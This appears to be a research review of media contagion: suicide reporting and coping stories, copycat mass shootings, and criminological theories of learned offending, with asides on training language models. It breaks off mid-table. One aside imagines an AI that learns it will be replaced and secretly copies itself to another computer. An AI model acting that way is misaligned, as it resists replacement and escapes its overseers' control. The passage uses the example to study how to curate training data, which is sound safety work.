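Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that readers may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as a normal response to difficulties, or learn about a method. Learning about a method is closer to acquisition, and the other two are closer to performance. If reports only affected the choice of method, the total number of suicides would not have risen. The findings also provide some evidence for identification, since the increase was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other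 celebrities, some of them little-known regional politicians. But the studies of entertainers also tended to examine a single, very famous person, so fame could explain the difference as well as occupation could.

The 13% estimate is probably somewhat too high, because small studies with null results seem to be missing from the literature and three of the 14 studies concerned the same actor, Robin Williams. With only one of those three included, the estimate fell to 10%. The effect also varies. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* found no apparent increase there after Williams's death, although three other studies had found one after the same event. Even so, 10% would be a large effect for news coverage. The financial crisis of 2009 was associated with a 6% increase, over a longer period. For any one person, other causes of suicide usually matter more than the news, but news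 of a famous person's death reaches millions of people at once.

### Articles about people who coped

The null result for general reporting could mean that ordinary articles have no effect, or that the effects of harmful and protective articles cancel out. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, had already tried to separate harmful articles from protective ones. They collected 497 articles about suicide published in Austria's 11 largest national newspapers in the first half of 2005. Coders recorded dozens of features, many taken from 15 sets of guidelines for journalists. For each article, the researchers compared the suicide rate in the week starting on the day of publication with the rate in the week starting two weeks earlier. They skipped the week in between because television might have carried the story first,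 and used only regions where the newspaper reached more than 10% of the population.

A statistical method that groups articles with similar features produced four types.

| Type of article | Typical content | Correlation with the change in suicide rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide case | One person's death, often in a short article | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Mastery of crisis | Someone who considered suicide but found another way to cope | −0.11 |
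| Epidemiological facts | Research and statistics, often with several deaths | 0.12 |
| Expert opinion | Experts' views, corrected myths, helpline details | 0.10 |

The researchers called the decrease in suicides after stories of coping the *Papageno effect*. In Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, Papageno despairs because he thinks he has lost the woman he loves, until three boys remind him that he has other options. The newspapers printed similar stories about real people. In one, the singer Tom Jones recalled having suicidal thoughts before his first hit.

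More surprisingly, suicides rose after articles featuring expert opinion, even though these articles had about four features each that the guidelines list as protective, far more than any other type. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues point out that the experts' advice often appeared alongside alarming claims about worsening social problems. Alternatively, editors may call an expert when local suicides are already rising, in which case the article would be a result of the increase.

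All these correlations are small. The researchers tested more than 40 features, so about two would have reached statistical significance by chance. Eleven reached significance, but articles from the same region and week share the same death figures, so they are not independent observations and the evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests. The study also compared whole regions, and nobody knows which articles the people in them had read.

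A larger study in Toronto, *Is the narrative the message?*, examined 6,367 articles from 2011 to 2014 and found a similar contrast. Coders classed an article as potentially harmful if it described a celebrity's suicide or gave the method in someone else's. They classed an article as potentially protective if it included something like an alternative to suicide and didn't mention any suicide or attempt, so a report of a suicide could not count as protective even if it included helpful advice. Suicides increased after the harmful articles and declined after the protective ones.

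### Trials of coping stories

Researchers can ethically run randomised trials of stories about recovery, but not of stories they expect to cause deaths. For *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (2022), Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues obtained the individual data from eight randomised trials with 2,350 participants in Austria and Australia. In one trial, some participants read a newspaper article about a man who got through a crisis with help from a crisis line. The others read an article by the same journalist, with the same pictures, about residents annoyed by a building project.

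The main analysis covered 569 vulnerable people, such as those with more suicidal thoughts than most participants. Those who read or watched a personal story of recovery afterwards scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on suicidal thinking than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the story group had a better score than about 59% of the comparison group. Among all 1,138 participants in the same six trials, the difference was only 0.06 and not significant, so most of the benefit seems to have gone to vulnerable people.

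When the researchers also included stories told by professionals or peers, such as a doctor describing a patient's recovery, the effect for vulnerable people fell to 0.13 and was no longer significant. This fits the weak results for expert articles in Austria, but the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that personal stories work better.

Random assignment makes these results much better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of death rates. But the trials measured thoughts, often indirectly through questions about reasons for living, and followed people for four weeks at most. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so a slightly better score may not mean fewer deaths. The pooled trials found no clear change in willingness to seek help. However, *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* found that young people who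 watched a boy describe getting help and recovering had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards and were still more willing to seek help four weeks later.

### A song about a crisis line

In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the telephone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which people in the United States can now reach by calling 988. In the song, a person in despair calls the line, and the call becomes a turning point. The song reached number three in the American charts, so researchers could look for a Papageno effect in actual suicide deaths.

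Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline calls and suicides*, used Twitter to identify when the song got the most attention. They chose three events in advance: the song's release and two performances at televised award ceremonies. Over the 34 days in these periods, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9%. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 10.1%).

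The evidence that calls increased is fairly strong, since they rose after each of the three events and rose most after the one that got the most attention. The evidence that deaths fell is weaker, because no single event was followed by a statistically significant fall, and the combined fall was no longer significant when the researchers added two smaller peaks of attention. The estimates also imply one fewer death for every 40 additional calls. That seems a large effect for calls alone, so either the song also helped people who never called or the estimated fall in deaths is too large.

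Suicide prevention week fell in the middle of the weeks when the song drew the most attention, and another well-known musician had died by suicide in July. The researchers adjusted for both events, but they had to assume how long each one's effect lasted. If the rise after the musician's death faded sooner than the 60 days they allowed, they would have wrongly attributed some of the decline to the song. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center, in *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides*, called the study well designed but noted that it can't establish causality.

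### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

At the end of March 2017, four weeks before Logic's song came out, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a schoolgirl's suicide. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues reported in 2019 that after the release, suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 rose above the forecast level and stayed higher for the rest of the year, though the increase appeared only in boys.

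Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, doubted this result. Imitation is usually strongest among people who resemble the person portrayed, in this case girls. The forecast had also largely missed a rise in suicide among young people since 2008. After removing that trend from the same monthly data, Romer still found an increase among boys in April, but also an equally large one in March, when almost nobody could have seen the series. The increase among girls was smaller, occurred only in April, and was not statistically significant.

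Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys account for most suicides in this age group and might well identify with the heroine's distress. They attributed the increase in March to advance publicity. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020) that this explanation would require trailers to have as much effect as the series.

Romer is more convincing about March, because an increase that begins before the release is poor evidence that the series had an effect. The reanalysis is less convincing about the later months. It estimated the trend from all 60 months of data, including the nine after the release, so it would have treated part of any lasting effect as trend and removed it. Monthly totals may be too coarse to settle the question. Another team, using a different method, found an increase in suicides among 10- to 19-year-olds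 in the three months after the release, with a confidence interval from 5.5% to 21.1%.

Some viewers may also have benefited while others were harmed. In a survey Romer helped conduct about the second season, vulnerable viewers who watched to the end were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched. Vulnerable viewers who stopped partway seemed to do worse. Perhaps they missed the parts that made the story bearable, but they may also have stopped because they were already feeling worse. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles about the series, found reports of both benefit and harm, but the articles' methods were too weak to establish a cause.

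There is even less evidence on other fiction. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* found only two studies of deaths with adequate methods, and both were about *13 Reasons Why*. The case for the Werther effect therefore depends mostly on news about real people. *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment* reports that Netflix removed the scene of the heroine's death from *13 Reasons Why* in 2019.

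### Guidelines for journalists

The best-known test of changing how newspapers report suicide took place in Vienna. Suicides on the city's underground railway had been rising since 1984, amid sensational reporting. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and persuaded newspapers to change how they covered them. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, suicides and attempts on the underground fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to three in the second, and remained low for years.

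Deaths often fall by chance after a single bad half-year, but chance would not normally keep them low for so long. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* also describes some evidence that the national rate fell, which makes it less likely that the deaths had only moved elsewhere. However, there was no comparison city, and an early analysis found no significant link between individual reports and clusters of deaths. The association had also asked newspapers to report less, or not at all, so we can't use the Vienna case to separate the effect of different reporting from the effect of less reporting.

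The World Health Organization first published guidelines on reporting suicide in 2000, and released the current edition in 2023 with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Its 14 recommendations include telling readers where to find help, taking special care when reporting celebrity suicides, and leaving out the method, the location and any pictures. Earlier editions focused mainly on avoiding harm, but recent ones also recommend reporting how people cope with suicidal thoughts.

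*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries to see whether such guidelines work. In the table below, a ratio of 1.33 means the share of articles following a recommendation rose by a third after the guidelines came out.

| Recommendation | Studies | Ratio, after to before (95% confidence interval) |
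|---|---|---|
| Explain the facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Don't reduce the reasons to a single cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Don't make it the top story or repeat it unduly | 6 | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.12) |

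Journalists have clearly become better at leaving out the method, which matters because deaths by the reported method increased the most in the 2020 meta-analysis. There is no clear evidence that they print more stories of coping. In interviews for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* (2026), one man who had been shown such stories said he had never seen one in a newspaper.

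Only three studies measured deaths. Together they found 3% fewer suicides after the guidelines, but the confidence interval runs from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, so the guidelines could have helped a lot or not at all. The largest fall was in Austria, and it was clearest in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. The results were weaker in Canada, where some journalists opposed the guidelines. Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm and may do good, which is a reasonable basis for using them. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the guidelines from the many other things that change a country's suicide rate over the same years.

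### Changing the event or adding a comment

Almost none of this research compares two accounts of the same event. The protective stories are about people who lived, while the harmful ones are mostly about people who died. The trials compared recovery stories with articles about unrelated topics, such as a building project. So the evidence is stronger for reporting on people who survive than for describing the same death more carefully. In Austria, articles that included expert advice and corrected myths about suicide did no better than plain reports, and perhaps did worse.

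Someone who rewrites training text for a language model faces a similar choice. Suppose a story describes an AI that learns it will be replaced and secretly copies itself to another computer. One rewrite could keep the copying and add a researcher who explains why it was wrong. Another could have the AI consider copying itself, decide against it, and tell its operators about its concerns. The research on suicide reporting supports the second rewrite. Next-token training gives another reason to prefer it, because a comment placed after the copying can't change the model's score on the text that describes the copying.

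However, coping stories may not affect language models the way they affect people. They seem to help mainly people who are already struggling and see themselves in the person who recovered. A language model in pretraining isn't in a crisis, and it is unclear whether it treats AI characters as examples of what it is. If it does, as Tice and colleagues' account implies, a story about an AI that resists temptation could affect the model's later behaviour.

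The guidelines also distinguish between leaving out the method, which withholds knowledge, and telling a story of coping, which offers the reader a different thing to do. A developer could likewise remove operational details from a training text, change what its characters choose, or do both. An experiment that only did both at once would not show which edit had changed the model.

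## Copying of mass attacks and the effect of publicity

If news of a suicide can lead to further suicides, news of a mass killing might lead to further killings. The Trace (2023), a news site about gun violence, distinguishes contagion, in which each attack briefly raises the chance of another so that attacks cluster in time, from copycatting, in which an attacker uses an earlier attack as a template. Either could happen without the other. Someone who copies an attack from ten years earlier doesn't create a cluster, and school shootings would tend to cluster during term time even without copying, because they happen only when schools are open.

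### Clusters in time

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, used a "self-exciting" model, a statistical model in which each event makes another more likely for a while. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. The expected number of killings on day t is

N(t) = N₀(t) + n × Σ P(t − tᵢ)

Here N₀(t) is the number expected without contagion, which the researchers took from a running average of the data. The sum covers all earlier killings, and tᵢ is the day of each one. Each killing sets off n further killings on average, and P is the share of these that happen t − tᵢ days later. This share is largest on the next day and then shrinks by the same proportion every day.

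Their main data set contained 232 American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four deaths. The best estimate of n was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.56), with an average delay of 13.3 days (4.6 to 58.6). This delay is an average, not a cut-off, although people often quote it as a 13-day danger period. A mass killing happened about every 12.5 days, so the chance of one on a typical day was about 8%. By these estimates, each killing raised that chance by about two percentage points the next day and by less than one percentage point two weeks later. For 188 school shootings, n was 0.22 and the average delay was also about 13 days.

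Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to cause a sensation. But their estimate of n for these shootings was also 0.28, with a wider interval (0 to 0.62), so the data don't show that less deadly shootings are less contagious. Attacks close together in time were no closer geographically than other attacks. This would make sense if national news spread the idea, but the researchers did not measure news coverage.

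Lankford and Tomek (2018), in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, compared the same 232 killings with 500 sets of random dates and found no short-term contagion. In the actual data, 71% of the killings came within two weeks of the previous one, compared with about 69% for the random dates. Random events cluster more than most people expect. Macmillan Learning's *Could Mass Killings Be Contagious?* (2016) gives the example of wartime Londoners who saw patterns in where German bombs fell, which a later analysis found to be random.

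Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* that their contagion model also predicts 71%. Counting killings within two weeks therefore can't show which account is right. The two accounts differ more over shorter periods, because contagion should produce extra killings in the first few days and a shortfall after about a week. The contagion model fitted this pattern better and also did better on 102 later killings that the researchers had not used to build it.

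This answers Lankford and Tomek's test well, but random dates at a constant rate are a weak alternative to test against. Anything that makes killings more frequent in some weeks than in others will produce short gaps between them. In *Random Acts of Violence?*, King and Jacobson (2017) studied 323 killings from 2006 to 2016 and found them evenly spread over time. Within a single type, such as family killings, the time since the last one did not seem to predict when the next would occur.

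The choice of data matters even more than the choice of test. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, estimated from the data how contagion fades, and applied the same method to four lists of American mass shootings.

| List | Period | Shootings | Further shootings set off by each | Share of these within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
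| Brady Campaign | 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford | 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones | 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

Real contagion is unlikely to end within two weeks on one list of shootings but have barely begun by then on another. Boyd and Molyneux assumed that the background rate of shootings never changes, which may explain part of the problem. *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (Jetter and Walker, 2018) reports that the Gun Violence Archive recorded more than one mass shooting a day in summer and fewer than one every two days in January. With a constant background rate, a method of this kind has to attribute the summer increase to contagion.

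Recent work has not settled whether mass attacks prompt further attacks. Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion*, found no prominent contagion among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, examined whether contagion depends on the attacker's survival. Using 200 public shootings from 1966 to 2024, they estimated that each attack with a surviving perpetrator set off, on average, 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene (95% interval 0.09 to 0.81). As an explanation, they suggest that trials keep survivors in the news longer.

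There are two reasons to doubt this estimate. First, the method allowed only positive effects, so an interval above zero is not in itself evidence of contagion. Second, the effect seemed to last about 20 days when the whole period was analysed together, but only about two days before 2000 and four days afterwards. The longer estimate probably reflects a change in how often attacks happened over the decades. Diouane and Silver found that the model fitted poorly when they combined the two periods.

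The rarity of these attacks limits every such study. Two hundred attacks in 58 years is one every 106 days on average. If the dates were random, about 25 attacks would fall within two weeks of the one before, and by chance the number could easily be anywhere from 16 to 34. A modest contagion effect would be hard to detect amid that variation. A broader definition gives researchers more events, but it adds many shootings that hardly anyone outside the area heard about, which are unlikely to have inspired a stranger.

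### Does news coverage cause further attacks?

Coverage and later shootings could be linked simply because shootings make news. Jetter and Walker therefore used disasters, which change the amount of coverage but have nothing to do with American gunmen. When a disaster fills the evening news, less time is left to cover shootings. If fewer shootings follow, the reduced coverage is a plausible reason.

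Their 2018 paper covered ABC's evening news and 912 shootings in which at least four people were shot, from 2013 to mid-2016. They estimated that coverage caused about three mass shootings in the following week, or more than half of the total. A revised version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), covered 2006 to 2017. To isolate the effect of coverage, it used earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic activity in countries where many Americans live, since such events draw news coverage away from shootings. An increase of one standard deviation in shooting news raised the number of mass shootings by 73% of a standard deviation, and the effect faded after three or four weeks.

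These estimates seem too large, though the direction of the effect may still be right. An effect of 0.73 would mean that changes in coverage account for roughly half of the variation in mass shootings. Yet nearly half of American shootings with four or more deaths are family killings, which usually have private causes.

By contrast, James Alan Fox and colleagues found in 2021 that public mass shootings led to large increases in news coverage, but that these increases did not lead to more shootings, according to The Trace. They measured coverage in newspapers, on television and on a news wire, and separated public mass shootings from other kinds. Focusing on public shootings, which are the most likely to inspire imitation, left them with a smaller sample, so they could have missed a modest effect.

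### Attackers who cited earlier attackers

Attackers could be copying one another even if their attacks did not cluster in time. *When severe violence becomes a script* notes that studies of attack dates test whether the number of attacks rises, while case studies test whether one particular offender influenced another.

Lankford and Silva (2024) conducted the largest case study, which PsyPost reports in *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*. They collected 205 attackers whose writings, social media posts or police files linked them to a role model, and compared these pairs with 2,000 simulated pairs that matched copycats with randomly chosen attackers. The real pairs were nearly three times as likely to share the same type of location, and were more alike in age and race. On average, the copycats attacked nearly eight years after their role models, and almost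 80% waited more than a year. A search for clusters within two weeks would miss nearly all of these copycats.

The copycats also killed ten fewer people on average than their role models. PsyPost mentions the possibility that an act loses intensity each time someone copies it. But attackers often become famous because they killed unusually many people, so most later attacks will be less deadly than theirs, whether or not anyone is copying.

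Langman (2018), in *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, looked only at attackers who had acknowledged being influenced by role models. Most felt drawn to their role models as people and had not learned how to attack from them. In Bandura's terms, the example seems to have affected performance more than acquisition. Notoriety may give an attacker the kind of status that makes people more willing to imitate someone. Jetter and Walker quote two attackers who linked killing with becoming famous.

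However, Jetter and Walker later argued that mass shooters copy earlier attacks but do not seek fame. They found that mass shootings were more common on or after the anniversaries of infamous ones, but no less common on days when other events, such as the Super Bowl or the Academy Awards, would predictably dominate the news. The second finding is very weak evidence, because those two events cover only 24 days in 12 years, on which we would expect only one or two mass shootings anyway.

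All these case studies start with people who attacked, so we can't use them to estimate how dangerous it is to admire an attacker. Suppose that 100,000 people are fascinated by past attackers and ten of them commit an attack. Researchers who study only those ten will find the fascination in every case, although 99,990 other people shared it and did not attack. A comparison with people who lack this interest would help, but it might not reveal the cause. Someone who already intends to kill may look for predecessors, and might have attacked without finding any. The role model could then have affected the choice of place or date but not the decision to attack.

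### Withholding names and images

Campaigns such as No Notoriety ask journalists not to publish attackers' names and pictures. The campaigns reason that fame is a reward, and that people who see an attacker receive it may want it too. A version of this policy listed by NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, would let journalists report everything else in as much detail as they like. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) doubts that audiences would accept complete anonymity. It describes a milder proposal from the magazine Mother Jones to use the name less, limit portraits and ban pictures that glorify the attacker.

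Guidelines on suicide reporting put more weight on leaving out the method, and the evidence for doing so is better, since deaths by a particular method rise after it is reported. If the same is true of attacks, withholding only the name could be a mistake. Langman's finding that attackers are drawn more to a person than to a technique supports the focus on identity, but it comes from a small, selected group.

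None of these studies directly tests whether withholding attackers' names prevents attacks. Jetter and Walker measured the amount of coverage, not whether it named anyone, and they recommend less reporting. Lankford and Silva infer the benefit of withholding names from how much copycats know about their role models.

A direct test would also take a long time. Diouane and Silver's data contain 123 public mass shootings since 2000, or about five a year. If withholding names prevented one attack in ten, researchers would need roughly 300 years of data on each side of the change for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it prevented half of all attacks, about ten years on each side would be enough. Readers lose little when a name is left out, so editors could reasonably do it without proof, but they probably won't be able to tell from the statistics any time soon whether it worked.

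### A very rare outcome in a vast audience

Laboratory experiments on media violence measure an average change in mild behaviour among a few hundred people. ABC's evening news has about eight million viewers. If a week of its coverage led one of them to commit an attack, the average viewer's risk would have risen by one in eight million, which is too small for any laboratory experiment to detect. A report could even disgust almost everyone, making the average viewer slightly gentler for an evening, and still inspire one attack.

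Tests of language models can also miss rare cases. If a model chose the harmful action in none of the 4,174 scenarios that Tice and colleagues generated, its true rate on scenarios of that kind could still be as high as one in 1,400. The rare case among television viewers is an unusual person whom researchers can't identify in advance, but with a language model that all users share, it is an unusual prompt or an unlikely response from the model. Developers can search for such prompts and repeat a test millions of times.

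The desire for fame has no obvious counterpart in pretraining. Publicity could still matter, because a notorious attack may appear in thousands of documents and so affect the model's weights far more often than an obscure one. Developers could test this by training one model on many reports of the same events and another on only a few. They could also test the effect of naming attackers, which nobody has managed to do with the news, by training two models on reports that are identical except that one set leaves out the names.

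## Studies of offenders: learning techniques, motives and excuses

Langman distinguishes between learning a method and being drawn to a person. Research on ordinary offenders, who are numerous enough to follow by the thousand, makes a similar distinction. People who learn crime from others may learn a skill, such as how to start a car without a key, or a reason to think that taking the car is acceptable. A passage of training text can also contain either one without the other.

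### Techniques and definitions

The American criminologist Edwin Sutherland published the final version of his theory of differential association in 1947. According to *Learning Theories*, a chapter in a university textbook, Sutherland wanted to refute the idea that people inherit criminality, and set out the theory in nine propositions. The first is that people learn criminal behaviour. Sutherland argued that they learn it mostly from those close to them, and that they learn both techniques, which can be complicated or very simple, and motives and attitudes. These include what he called definitions, which make breaking a law seem acceptable or unacceptable. For example, "insurers expect everyone to exaggerate" is a definition favourable to crime, while "exaggerating a claim is stealing from the other customers" is an unfavourable one.

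In Sutherland's theory, people turn to crime when the definitions they have learned that are favourable to breaking the law outweigh the unfavourable ones. Definitions carry more weight if people meet them often, over a long period, early in life or from someone who matters to them. Knowing how to commit a crime doesn't affect this balance. A locksmith knows more about opening doors than most burglars do, but has presumably learned strong reasons not to burgle.

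The balance is hard to test because nobody can count the definitions a 15-year-old has encountered. If the teenager steals, a supporter of the theory can always suppose that the definitions favourable to crime outweighed the others. Developers of a language model have the whole training text and could estimate how many passages excuse fraud and how many condemn it, but they would still have to guess how much weight each passage carries.

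Sutherland also thought that films and newspapers played a fairly small part in making people criminal, because people learn crime mainly in close relationships. A language model has no close relationships and learns from text alone, so his theory applies to it only if text can teach what Sutherland thought people learned from friends and family.

Sutherland said little about how the learning works. In 1966, Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers explained it using the principles of operant conditioning (Krohn et al., 1987). In their version, people keep offending if it brings more reward than punishment, and the reward can be money or the approval of friends. Definitions work partly as cues to which acts will be rewarded, much as an observed reward does in Cigales's account of imitation. Akers later gave imitation a separate role, mainly in a person's first attempts at a crime.

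A meta-analysis of studies testing this expanded theory found that offending was quite strongly related to having friends who offend and to holding attitudes favourable to crime, which the theory calls "definitions". Offending was only modestly related, at best, to rewards and to imitation. Imitation is the part of the theory closest to the simple idea that people copy what they see, so that idea has weaker support than the theory's claims about friends and attitudes. The size of the relationships varied considerably with the methods researchers used.

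A rival explanation for these relationships is that offenders choose company like themselves. A boy who already steals has a motive to decide that stealing is fine, and he may get on best with other boys who steal, just as an aggressive teenager may choose violent games. Researchers have known since Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck's work in 1950 that delinquents tend to have delinquent friends, but the correlation alone can't show whether the friends or the delinquency came first.

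### Offenders who could not choose their company

Inmates don't choose whom they are locked up with, so prisons offer a better test. Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007), in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, studied 8,216 young offenders released from 169 juvenile facilities in Florida between mid-1997 and mid-1999. Judges and officials sent different kinds of offender to different facilities, so a comparison between facilities would have been misleading. Bayer and colleagues instead compared youths who had been in the same facility at different times, when the mix of other inmates happened to differ. For burglary, the core of their calculation is roughly:

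Rᵢ = β₀ × Hᵢ × Pᵢ + β₁ × (1 − Hᵢ) × Pᵢ + other factors

Rᵢ is 1 if youth i faced a new burglary charge within a year of release, and 0 otherwise. Hᵢ is 1 if the youth already had a burglary on record, and 0 otherwise. Pᵢ is the share of the other inmates with a burglary on record, giving more weight to those who overlapped with the youth for longer. β₀ is positive if being held with burglars strengthens an existing habit, and β₁ is positive if it turns other youths into burglars. The other factors include a separate baseline for each facility.

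For burglary, β₀ was 0.19. Among youths who already had a burglary on record, a typical increase in the share of burglars in their company, 16 percentage points, raised the chance of a new burglary charge from 13.6% to 16.6%. The 13.6% looks low for this group, since about 14% of the whole sample faced such a charge, but the three-point rise doesn't depend on it. For serious drug offences, a typical increase raised the chance from 28.5% to 31.6%. The effect was statistically significant for six of the ten types of crime. Among youths with no record of a given crime, company had no detectable effect, and the estimates were negative as often as positive. Averaged over all ten crimes, the coefficient was 0.111 for youths with a record of the crime (β₀) and 0.006 for those without (β₁).

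The method depends on youths arriving at close to random times. To check this, Bayer and colleagues predicted each youth's chance of reoffending from age, record, neighbourhood and other details. The predictions were almost unrelated to changes in the mix of inmates within a facility, as expected if nobody was matching arrivals to the inmates already there. Gang members arriving together could also have produced the study's result, but youths released within a week of each other were hardly more likely to share a postal code (2.8%) than all youths released from the same facility (2.7%).

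The researchers counted new charges, which measure performance rather than acquisition, so young offenders may still teach one another new crimes. A burglar might have learned how to steal cars and never done it. Similarly, Bayer and colleagues suggest that knowledge about a crime may be most useful to someone who already specialises in it, and so most likely to lead to action. The charges would also miss anyone who had learned how to avoid arrest.

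*Prison as a Criminal School* (Damm and Gorinas, 2020), a study of the whole Danish prison population, supports part of the Florida result. There too, being held with other offenders did not lead inmates to take up new types of crime. It did strengthen existing habits for crimes that need planning or contacts, such as burglary and selling stolen goods, especially among inmates held with more experienced criminals. But violent offenders held with others of the same specialty were less likely to reoffend, whereas in Florida the same kind of company had increased aggravated assault.

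French evidence suggests that inmates can also pick up new types of crime from each other. Johnsen and Khoury (2024), in *Peer Effects in Prison*, cite a study by Philippe in which an additional cellmate held for a drug or property crime made an inmate more likely to commit that type of crime, whatever the inmate's own record. The difference from the Florida finding may arise because cellmates spend far more time together than people who share a building. It is therefore plausible that peers only strengthened existing habits in Florida's juvenile facilities, but this is not a general rule.

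### Skills, contacts or attitudes

An inmate who reoffends after mixing with burglars may have learned a skill, met an accomplice or come to think differently about burglary. Johnsen and Khoury looked for accomplices in Norwegian records of 141,018 prison stays. They compared pairs of inmates who overlapped in a prison with pairs who just missed each other because one entered a few months earlier or later. Overlapping raised by 38% the chance that police would later suspect both inmates of the same crime. Serving time with more experienced inmates also raised the number of later charges, by 6% for a typical difference in experience. The effects were stronger among inmates who resembled each other. Johnsen and Khoury interpret the results as a sign that contacts matter more than skills.

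The Florida figures partly fit this. The peer effect was larger in day programmes (0.171), where youths from the same area met and then went home, than in residential facilities (0.100). The day programmes had large effects for car theft and drug crimes, both of which depend on finding buyers. A language model in pretraining can't meet an accomplice, so any part of the prison effect that comes from contacts does not apply to it.

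The study that comes closest to directly comparing the spread of skills and attitudes also comes from juvenile facilities in Florida. In *Breaking Bad*, Stevenson (2017) found that youths held with aggressive peers from unstable homes committed more crime after release and developed attitudes more favourable to crime. This happened even where the youths were unlikely to meet again, so committing crimes together is unlikely to explain it. The effect also persisted after Stevenson adjusted for the peers' criminal experience and gang membership. If youths had mainly learned skills from their peers, the most experienced peers should have had the most influence, and adjusting for experience should have removed much of the effect.

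In an earlier version of the work, Stevenson also studied alternative schools for delinquent youths, where peers' experience and gang connections did matter, but only when the peers lived in the same city. This again suggests that contacts were what mattered. Experience is also an imperfect measure of skill, since an incompetent thief can have a long record. And what spread in the residential facilities included impulsivity and aggression, which are closer to temperament than to what Sutherland called definitions. The study gives good grounds for doubting that technique was the main influence, but weaker grounds for thinking that reasons were.

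### Five techniques of neutralization

Sutherland's theory did not specify what the definitions favourable to crime contain. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) disputed the view, held by many sociologists in the 1950s, that delinquents belonged to a subculture whose values were the opposite of respectable society's. Many delinquents seemed to feel guilt or shame when caught, and many admired honest people. They distinguished between people they could rob and people they could not. They also lived among parents and teachers who disapproved of crime, and it seemed unlikely that a child could ignore them all.

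Sykes and Matza concluded that most delinquents accept the ordinary rules but have learned excuses for breaking them. The law itself contains excuses, such as self-defence and insanity, and delinquents stretch the idea to cases no court would accept. Sykes and Matza called these excuses techniques of neutralization, because they neutralize disapproval, and described five:

- In *denial of responsibility*, offenders put the act down to forces beyond their control, such as unloving parents or a bad neighbourhood.
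- In *denial of injury*, they tell themselves that nobody was really hurt. Stealing a car becomes "borrowing", and vandalism becomes mischief against people who can afford the repairs.
- In *denial of the victim*, they admit the injury but think the victim deserved it, as when a pupil wrecks the classroom of an unfair teacher.
- In *condemnation of the condemners*, they turn attention to the faults of those who disapprove, for instance by calling the police corrupt.
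- In *appeal to higher loyalties*, they put a friend or a gang before the law without rejecting the law in general.

On this account, people can learn to offend without changing their values. A boy who still believes theft is wrong can steal from a shop as long as he has an excuse for stealing from that particular shop. Sykes and Matza regarded such excuses as a crucial part of Sutherland's definitions favourable to crime.

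### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Bandura reached a similar view from psychology. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that moral standards restrain people only when activated, and that people can disengage them in many ways. This would explain how someone can be considerate at home and cruel at work without changing their principles. His *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) groups the methods of disengagement by whether they distort the conduct itself, the person's responsibility for it, its consequences or the victim.

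Suppose a cashier takes $50 from the till. For each of the eight mechanisms, the table below lists an excuse the cashier might give and the closest technique in Sykes and Matza's list.

| Mechanism | The cashier's excuse | Nearest technique |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "My brother needs it for the rent." | Appeal to higher loyalties |
| Euphemistic labelling | "I'm only borrowing it." | Denial of injury |
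| Advantageous comparison | "The owners cheat the tax office out of thousands." | Condemnation of the condemners |
| Displacement of responsibility | "My supervisor told me to." | Denial of responsibility |
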